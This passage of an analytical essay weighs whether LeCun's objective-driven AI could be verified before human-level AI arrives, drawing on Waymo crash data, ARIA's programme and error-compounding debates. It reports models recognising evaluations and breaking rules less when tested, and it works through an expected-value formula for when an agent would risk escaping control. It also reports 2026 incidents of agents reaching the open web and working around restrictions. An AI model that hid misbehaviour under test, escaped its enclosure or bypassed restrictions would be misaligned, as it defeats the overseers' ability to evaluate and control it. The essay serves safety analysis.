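Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving unit, has the large-scale operating record closest to that of an objective-driven system. Its software predicts how other road users will move and plans a path meant to be safe and legal. The comparison is loose because Waymo has not published exactly how the software weighs safety against progress along the route, and because the cars can request information from remote staff in unusual situations.

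Waymo reported on 24 September 2026 that its cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver by the end of June. That is almost RAND's figure, but RAND's figure applies only to a record with no deaths. Waymo's safety data page, which covered 170.7 million miles through December 2025, did not list fatal crashes separately because that was too few miles for a statistically significant result.

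Waymo has enough data on injuries to compare its cars with human drivers. It counts the crashes that it must report to the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), and divides by its driverless miles. It compares this rate with police-reported crash rates for human drivers in the same counties, leaving out freeways and giving more weight to the areas where its own cars drive most. It also raises the human injury rate, because about 32 per cent of injury crashes are not reported to the police. This adjustment helps Waymo slightly. Without it, the reduction in injury crashes up to December 2025 would be about 73 per cent instead of 82.

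Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) made a separate comparison for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) in *Rise of the machines*. They read descriptions of 977 incidents involving several companies' self-driving vehicles, excluded those that were not crashes, and judged which of the rest a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Of the crashes they judged reportable, 64 involved Waymo's driverless cars. The table combines Waymo's latest figures with those in IIHS's summary of the study, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

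| Source and period | Driverless miles | Type of crash | Compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, to June 2026 | 270 million | Any injury | 82% fewer |
| | | Serious injury or death | 95% fewer |
| | | Pedestrian injured | 93% fewer |
| IIHS, 2021–2024 | 50 million | Any injury | 81% fewer |
| | | Any that people would normally report | 68% fewer |

The two methods agree closely on injuries, so the result is hard to dismiss as Waymo's own advertising, although both depend on mileage that the company publishes voluntarily. Teoh and his colleagues found that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91 per cent less often than human drivers did, and were rear-ended 40 per cent less often.

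The results vary more by city. IIHS found 76 per cent fewer reportable crashes in Phoenix, 35 per cent fewer in San Francisco, and 4 per cent more in Austin, where the sample was small. Teoh and colleagues state that their results apply only to the vehicles they studied. These are Level 4 vehicles, which drive themselves without human help. The NTSB, the US board that investigates transport accidents, explains that they can do so only within a restricted area. Waymo's comparison covers ordinary streets in cities with hardly any snow, so it is good evidence of how the vehicles will perform in Phoenix next month but much weaker evidence of how they would perform in Minneapolis in January.

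A year of deliveries without incident on the hospital's adult ward would be weak evidence that deliveries would go as well on a children's ward, where people run about and hide behind trolleys.

### A fault that caused no crashes

In December 2025 Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles because their software could make them drive past stopped school buses. Texas officials had counted at least 19 illegal passes, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls, Updates Software for Over 3000 Vehicles, US Regulator Says* (2025). A letter quoted by Government Technology describes one case in which a car passed a bus moments after a student had crossed in front of it, while the student was still in the road.

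According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, no collision resulted from the fault, so Waymo's injury figures would have been the same if its cars had stopped correctly at every bus. The report traces the fault to software released from 20 August 2025 onwards. Waymo's fleet had passed 100 million miles in July, before that software was released.

The company had updated every affected vehicle by 17 November, but the update may not have worked. On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2,895 vehicles because most of the incidents came after the update, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had received no school bus citation since March, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026). That is encouraging but hard to convert into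 a failure rate, because a violation may go uncited if nobody films it. To show that its cars fail at fewer than one stopped bus in 1,000, Waymo would need them to meet 3,000 in a row without a mistake, with somebody checking each time.

The school bus incidents also show how hard it is to infer the cause of behaviour from a record of it. The cars usually slowed or stopped before driving on, so they had probably detected the bus. They may then have misjudged when the children had finished crossing, or the software may have given too little weight to the rule compared with continuing the journey. A count of violations fits either explanation. LeCun's design would have an advantage here because, if engineers knew about an incident, they could replay it and inspect the predicted states and the cost assigned to each plan.

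A good record is equally ambiguous. A car may have avoided collisions because its guardrails work, or because it has not yet met a situation that would defeat them. This ambiguity matters more for a system whose options grow as it gets more capable than for a car, which can do little except steer, brake and accelerate.

Two later recalls concerned situations rare in ordinary driving. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* describes an empty Waymo car that came to an impassable flooded stretch of road in April 2026. In June, an NHTSA recall notice covered up to 3,871 driving systems that might enter closed construction zones on freeways.

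This is much like the process LeCun has in mind. It suits robotaxis because a fault usually affects one street at a time and Waymo can update its whole fleet within weeks. Waiting for a perfect car would also mean more deaths, if today's cars already prevent most of the injuries that human drivers would cause. But Waymo does not rely on its crash record alone. Before releasing new software, it tests the software against written criteria and prepares a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the remaining risk is reasonable. It then uses the crash record to check that argument.

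Even here, the supply of data is unreliable. Companies have to report crashes but not mileage, so nobody can calculate crash rates for Waymo's competitors. Teoh and colleagues call their method of reading every crash description "unsustainable" as fleets grow.

### When a system can recognise a test

In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to detect emissions tests and pollute less during them. The laboratory tests accurately measured how the cars behaved in the laboratory, but testers had to measure emissions on the open road to discover that the cars polluted more in normal driving.

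Language models can notice tests without being programmed to. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues gave several models a mix of 1,000 evaluations and real interactions from 61 datasets. Given one of each, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the evaluation as more test-like 83 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance and 92 per cent for human volunteers. Both models and people found tests easier to spot when the model was acting as an agent.

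Another 2025 study, by Apollo Research and OpenAI, suggests that models behave differently when they recognise a test. The researchers trained OpenAI's o3 model not to break rules secretly, and the rate of such behaviour in their tests fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent. But models broke rules less often when they thought they were being tested, so the researchers could not rule out that part of the improvement came from the model getting better at recognising tests.

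Those models are now well behind the best ones, and newer models are unlikely to be worse at recognizing tests. Developers can make tests more realistic, for example by replaying real tasks, or examine the network's internal signals for evidence that it is processing the situation as a test. Both help, but each new model may detect clues that the testers missed.

### Dangerous or uninformative

In a 2024 article in *Science*, Michael Cohen and colleagues, including Bengio and Russell, argued that the problem gets worse for long-term planning agents, which prefer the plan they expect to serve a goal best over a long period. Testing whether such an agent would escape human control is dangerous if testers give it a real chance to escape. If they give it a fake chance, a capable enough agent may recognise the fake and behave well, so testers could not tell from a pass what it would do with a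 real chance. Cohen and colleagues concluded that governments should not let developers build sufficiently capable agents of this kind.

A small calculation shows how much depends on the agent's confidence. Suppose it would gain G from a real escape and lose L if it fell for a test, perhaps because its developers would retrain it. If it gives a probability q to the opening being real, trying to escape is worth it only when

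$$qG>(1-q)L$$

With G = 10 and L = 90, the agent will try only if it is more than 90 per cent sure that the opening is real. This is partly good news, because the agent will also behave well in real use whenever it suspects a test. With G = 9,000, it will try if it is more than about 1 per cent sure. Testers can exploit this by staging an opening with a prize that large, which would tempt even an agent that is 98 per cent sure it is in a test. But this fails if the agent is 99.9 per cent sure, and larger prizes are harder to fake convincingly.

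The argument applies only to agents that plan far ahead and have something to gain from escaping. It doesn't apply to a tray robot that looks ten steps ahead, but it could apply to LeCun's full design, because the critic estimates costs well beyond the end of the plan.

His design would also let testers avoid part of the dilemma. Engineers could safely load a latent state into the planner and read the plan it chooses without carrying it out. If they used states logged during real operation, the planner would have few clues that anything was unusual. But the logs contain only situations that have already occurred. To test how the planner would respond to an opportunity that has never come up, such as an unguarded route out of the building's network, the engineers would have to construct the state themselves, and a good enough world model might represent what was odd about it.

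### The 2026 agent incidents

Some of these worries became practical in 2026. The hack of Hugging Face in July was one of many incidents. *AI apes fiction as OpenAI and Anthropic models go rogue* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports that by August both companies had admitted that experimental models had reached the open web without the companies' knowledge. In late September, *Frontier AI 'Incidents' go from a Trickle to a Flood* (Parekh, 2026), citing Axios, reported that the two companies and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes, and that OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models for the second time since July. In October, Anthropic reported that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, mostly by working around a restriction instead of stopping.

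LeCun blames the sandboxes rather than the agents, which he thinks did what people asked. He also told Forlini that many AI companies don't understand cybersecurity, and an OpenAI safety researcher had made a similar complaint that week.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, blames the agents themselves. He argues in *We must recall open-ended AI agents with internet access from the market* (2026) that nobody can trust the current generation and that companies should withdraw it until they can fix it, as they would a car with defective brakes.

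LeCun is right that a well-built enclosure would have stopped many of these actions. Engineers can build and check an enclosure, sometimes with a proof that covers every action the agent could send to its boundary.

But his explanation applies at least as well to the systems he wants to build. If the agents caused trouble by pursuing their stated goals too literally, a planner designed to pursue its stated objective would have the same fault unless someone wrote the missing limits into it. Some limits would be easy to write. For example, engineers can list the network addresses an agent may contact and enforce that list outside the agent, so that mistakes in its world model can't affect the restriction. It is much harder to write a rule against every unwelcome way of completing a task, because nobody would think of most of them beforehand.

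The incidents also test the turbojet analogy. Tens of thousands of episodes are enough to learn from, and so far people have survived them. But the companies did not notice some of them at the time, so they could not start fixing the problem. It is also unclear how closely today's failures resemble those of the next model. When investigators worked out why the Comet's fuselage had cracked, the metal could not adapt to what they had learned. An agent whose plan fails because engineers have closed one gap in its sandbox can search for another, and a better planner will be better at finding it.

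## Whether verification can come before human-level capability

Engineers who want to verify an objective-driven system before it gets good at working around their fixes have to finish in time. LeCun's case for the design therefore depends on the order of events as well as on the design itself. Three things have to happen:

1. The architecture works at scale, on tasks as varied as the ones people do.
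2. Someone verifies its safety parts (the guardrails, the critic and the networks behind them) at that scale.
3. Both happen before any AI system, of whatever design, reaches human level.

An objective-driven system that works at full scale is close to human level, so engineers would have to verify it almost as soon as it exists. They could practise on smaller versions, but a proof about a small network does not apply to a larger one. Companies that build other kinds of AI also have no reason to wait for them.

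The meaning of "human level" also matters. LeCun's standard requires both cognitive work, such as mathematics, programming, research and office tasks, and physical skill, such as clearing a table. An AI that outperformed every scientist but couldn't load a dishwasher would fall short of that standard, yet it could search for gaps in its enclosure or help to design its successor. For safety, the date when AI matches people at cognitive work is therefore the more important one, even if robots take years longer to match their physical skill.

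### The argument that language models cannot get there first

LeCun expects to have time because he thinks the leading companies have chosen a method that can't reach human level. In a July 2025 onstage interview, transcribed in Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* (2025), he called language models useful but "a dead end" for reaching that level. Dina reported that he still held this view a year later.

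The mathematical part of LeCun's argument is the formula (1 − e)ⁿ, which gives the chance that an answer of n tokens contains no error if each token independently has a chance e of being wrong. In *SSL, JEPA, World Models and the Future of AI*, a 2025 seminar talk at New York University, LeCun concluded from this formula that language models are "doomed" and that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)". In a 2024 interview (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Yann Lecun*), he had called the independence of errors "a very strong assumption".

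Miranda (2026) points out in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* that the formula also assumes the same error rate for every token. If the rate is constant and the model never repairs an error, a rate of one per cent halves the chance of a correct answer about every 70 tokens.

Repairs change the result completely. Suppose each token has a probability e of taking a correct answer off track and a probability r of bringing a wrong one back. The chance that the answer is on track after n tokens is then

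$$P_n=\frac{r}{e+r}+\frac{e}{e+r}\,(1-e-r)^n$$

With e at one per cent and r at five per cent, this levels off at 83 per cent as the answer gets longer, whereas LeCun's formula keeps falling towards zero. Miranda proposes comparing the two models with data from real systems but reports no results.

A checker helps even if the model never notices its own mistakes. At an error rate of one per cent, LeCun's formula gives a 500-token proof a 0.7 per cent chance of being correct. A model that makes 1,000 independent attempts therefore has a 99.9 per cent chance of producing at least one correct proof, and a proof checker such as Lean can reject the failures. A 2,000-token proof would take more than 500 million attempts on average. But if the model has an outline with 20 steps of 100 tokens each, and Lean checks each step separately, the model needs an average of about 55 attempts at single steps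 to finish the proof.

Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) raise a different objection to the formula in *Beyond Exponential Decay*. They argue that only 5 to 10 per cent of tokens depend on distant parts of the text, and that errors elsewhere rarely matter. If 90 tokens out of 1,000 are important and each has a one per cent error rate, the text is correct 40 per cent of the time, compared with 0.004 per cent if every token counts. If the important tokens have a five per cent error rate, the chance drops to one per cent. Long texts stay reliable only if the number of important tokens grows more slowly than the text does. Arbuzov and colleagues expect this but have not measured it.

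*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) supports LeCun's position, but it assumes that later tokens can never undo an error. That assumption doesn't fit a proof that the model can revise, but it does fit many actions that can't be reversed, such as an agent sending an email or a robot hitting something. The formula therefore applies better to agents than to AI mathematicians. It also applies to LeCun's own planner, whose world model feeds each prediction into the next. His remedy is to have the system look again and replan, which is another way of correcting errors.

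LeCun has other arguments that don't depend on the formula. One is that language models learn from text, and he estimates that a four-year-old has taken in more data through the eyes than the largest models have read. Another is that a language model spends the same amount of computation on each token, however hard the question is. That is true, but a model can spend more computation on a harder question by writing out more steps. LeCun partly allowed for this in July 2025, when he said that people do most of their thinking in their heads rather than in writing, but made an exception for mathematics and "perhaps coding". AI has since made some of its largest gains in those fields.

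He also told Manyika that systems which generate many answers and select the best are "no longer pure LLMs". This definition makes his claim easier to defend but less useful for judging whether verification can come first, because companies can add search, checkers and memory to their language models. One of these combinations could reach human level before verification is possible, even though it wouldn't count as a pure language model.

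### What language models can and cannot do

In the 2024 interview, LeCun said language models could not plan for situations they had never encountered and would have to "regurgitate the template" from their training. Mathematics competitions are a fair test of this because the problems are new each year. In July 2025, language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and AI has since advanced much further in mathematics.

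In *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 thesis of a British research programme, Ammann notes that Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit on its own. Human engineers would have needed an estimated 2 to 17 weeks to do the same work.

Other evidence supports LeCun. Although taking the most common of many answers raised accuracy by 17.9 percentage points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Arbuzov and colleagues point out that this method fails when a model lacks a fact it needs, because every attempt then goes wrong in the same way.

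Lean can check whether an AI's proof is correct, but no program can check whether a report has selected the right findings. Success at writing proofs and programs therefore doesn't establish human-level capability across most cognitive tasks.

LeCun's case is stronger for physical skill. In his 2025 slides, he asked where his domestic robot and his Level 5 self-driving car, which could drive anywhere without help, were. Waymo's cars still drive themselves only within restricted areas. In the household simulations described earlier, language-model agents without predictive guardrails succeeded safely in fewer than a third of runs. LeCun is right that language models have not produced a capable household robot, but his own approach hasn't either. The best JEPA planner in the robot-arm tests described earlier failed almost half the time.

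### LeCun's dates and AMI Labs' results

In July 2025 LeCun said it would take "no less than five years" just to be on a good path to human-level AI, which means mid-2030 at the earliest. He added that it could take ten years, and probably more, because unforeseen obstacles always come up. In the 2026 interview with Manyika, he said the field still needs "a few conceptual breakthroughs".

He expects progress to be gradual, with systems reaching the level of a rat or a cat before that of a person, and he thinks this will leave time to make them safe. He acknowledged that designing the objectives and guardrails is "not a solved problem".

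AI has not progressed through animal levels of intelligence toward human level, though such gradual progress would help with verification. It solved Olympiad problems before it could clear a table. A robot with a cat's abilities would also be a poor test of the most important guardrails. If it couldn't predict people's intentions, it could pass every shutdown test and engineers would still learn little about how its successor would behave.

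On its website, AMI Labs promises open publications and open-source software, but the site presented no results as of June 2026. The published evidence for the design comes mostly from research papers, several co-written by LeCun. According to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026), preprints from his circle in late May supported the theory behind JEPA and showed that current models remain brittle. These findings fit the theorem about Gaussian worlds and the failed Push-T trials after a colour change, but none of the papers verifies a guardrail.

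The company may have made more progress in private. Michael Rabbat, its vice-president for world models, told a conference that the company was in a "research and building phase" and not discussing product plans, according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch article. But LeCun says that an unpublished advance isn't research, because researchers can fool themselves when nobody outside checks their work. By that rule, the company has yet to show that its architecture works at scale or that anyone can verify it at that scale.

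### A British programme that expected more time

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funding body, set out to develop verification before AI reached human-level capability. Its Safeguarded AI programme began in mid-2024 and is due to end in 2027, with a budget of £59 million according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. The programme originally aimed to build a gatekeeper that would let frontier AI, the most capable systems available, take only actions that came with a mathematical safety guarantee.

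The plan had three tracks: building tools for writing models, specifications and proofs; training AI to use them; and applying the results to physical systems such as energy grids. ARIA hoped that if gatekeepers proved valuable in business, people would come to agree that nobody should deploy powerful AI without one.

In November 2025, ARIA cancelled the next phase of the machine-learning track shortly before applications closed. David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that every frontier model of the past year had been more capable than expected. He now expected general models to soon acquire most of the skills the track was meant to develop, and thought the programme would probably have selected no team. ARIA later moved the track's £18 million to the tools.

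ARIA then dropped the planned second phase of work on physical systems, which was meant to show that offering AI through a gatekeeper was much safer than offering it as a general chatbot. ARIA had thought companies might not make high-risk AI openly available, but now says that rapid progress has falsified that hypothesis. Dalrymple became technical adviser, and Nora Ammann took over as director.

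Ammann also attributes the change to timely international agreement on gatekeepers becoming less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. Dalrymple's leading idea was a verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, which now use the internet to send data that once travelled on dedicated wires. There is a good precedent in an earlier programme by DARPA, the US defence research agency, in which formally verified software withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter.

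ARIA's experience shows how hard it is to have a gatekeeper ready in time, but not that gatekeepers can't work, because ARIA changed course before anyone could test one around a frontier system. The people who gave up the original plan had designed it and wanted it to succeed, so their judgement is more convincing than an outsider's doubts. The programme was also small; AMI Labs raised more than ten times as much in its first funding round. A larger programme might have moved faster, but more money for proofs would not have made governments agree to require them.

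### What AI-written proofs speed up

The progress that disrupted ARIA's schedule also makes verification easier. Dalrymple wants AI to write programs together with proofs that a small, trusted program can check. A proof has to cover every case, unlike a set of tests, which an AI can learn to pass without solving the problem.

AI is now very good at finding such proofs. An early system, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, solved three problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad with proofs that Lean checked, and AI provers have improved a great deal since then.

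Ammann expects that as proofs become easier to produce, trust will depend more on the specifications and assumptions behind them, which people have to understand and audit. Suppose verifying the hospital robot takes 100 weeks of work, with 60 spent on proofs and 40 on describing the corridor and deciding what counts as safe. If AI eliminated the work on proofs, 40 weeks would remain, so the whole job would be two and a half times as fast.

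AI can also reduce the remaining work by drafting the description and searching for cases the description misses. Ammann's programme is paying for tools to help people do this. But someone still has to decide whether a late lunch counts as harm, and some evidence takes time to collect however capable the AI is. At 20 deliveries a day, the hospital would need 150 days without a collision to show that the robot hits someone on fewer than one delivery in 1,000.

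A better prover also can't prove something false. If the robot's encoder gives a corridor the same latent state whether or not a child is in it, AI may find the counterexample sooner, but engineers still have to build a better encoder. With ordinary software, they can rewrite the program until the proof succeeds. This is one reason a firewall is a more promising place to start than a robot.

The AI helper also needs oversight, because it could suggest a specification that leaves out something important, even though it can't get a false proof past a sound checker. Ammann lists as an open question whether frontier models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030.

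### How much time the forecasts allow

In the July 2025 interview, LeCun said that machines would match or surpass people in nearly all domains, "possibly within the next decade". On that forecast, verification may have to be ready by about 2035 to come first.

He dismisses some of the shorter forecasts. He told Manyika that a small team working in secret can't reach human-level AI within a few years, because the problem requires the whole scientific community. This objection applies less to large companies that employ many researchers and build on published work.

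Suppose LeCun's approach is on a good path by mid-2030, works at scale three years later and takes another two years to verify. Verification would then finish in mid-2035. That would be about five years too late if another kind of AI matched people at cognitive work in 2030, and about five years early if that happened in 2040. Both the three years and the two years are guesses, and two years for verification is optimistic given how small the systems verified so far are.

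ARIA's experience is a reason to plan for the earlier date. Dalrymple told ARIA that measurements by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI capabilities, had also exceeded expectations. The trend covered the last four or five frontier models, so one unusual model could not explain it.

Those measurements covered software work, so they have little bearing on clearing tables or on cognitive tasks whose results no program can check. Even so, it would be unwise to rely on verification arriving before AI can do cognitive work at a human level. It is less clear whether verification will come before human-level physical skill, because LeCun's rivals are also far from achieving that skill.

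### What people could do if the order fails

Governments could forbid the most dangerous systems until someone can verify them. Cohen and co-authors proposed this for sufficiently capable agents that plan far ahead, and a compulsory gatekeeper would have a similar effect. But a ban needs broad agreement to work, and ARIA no longer expects that agreement in time. A company can also pause its own training for a while, as OpenAI has done twice with its most capable models, but that doesn't bind its competitors.

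LeCun prefers rules for particular uses of AI. When his interviewer in July 2025 objected that aviation is far more regulated than AI, he answered that AI for medical diagnosis or driving already needs careful testing and official approval. He thought chatbots needed no such rules because the risk of major harm was small. Regulating by use works reasonably well for a hospital robot, which has one job and a clear owner. It is harder to apply to a general agent that can do unrelated tasks, such as writing software and contacting a government website.

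He also argues that open-source AI is safer because more people can inspect it and fix its faults. That is a good argument that openness helps people find mistakes in a guardrail, but anyone with the code can also delete the guardrail, even if it is a term that the system itself can't change.

Verifying narrow systems avoids much of this difficulty, because it doesn't require objective-driven AI to work at scale or the whole world to agree. A verified firewall gives the same protection whether an attack comes from a person, a language model or a planner, but it can't stop an AI from persuading an engineer by phone to open a connection.

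The same approach could suit LeCun's design in limited settings. In industrial process control, one of AMI Labs' intended markets, a plant might have a few dozen measured quantities and well-understood limits on temperature and pressure. Ammann describes systems in which a main controller works with a monitor and a backup controller, and engineers certify the combination. An objective-driven planner could serve as the main controller without anyone first having to write a formula for "submission to humans". A hospital could likewise keep the tray robot off the ward until its safety filter and brakes had passed, even if other companies had already released far more capable systems without such a check.
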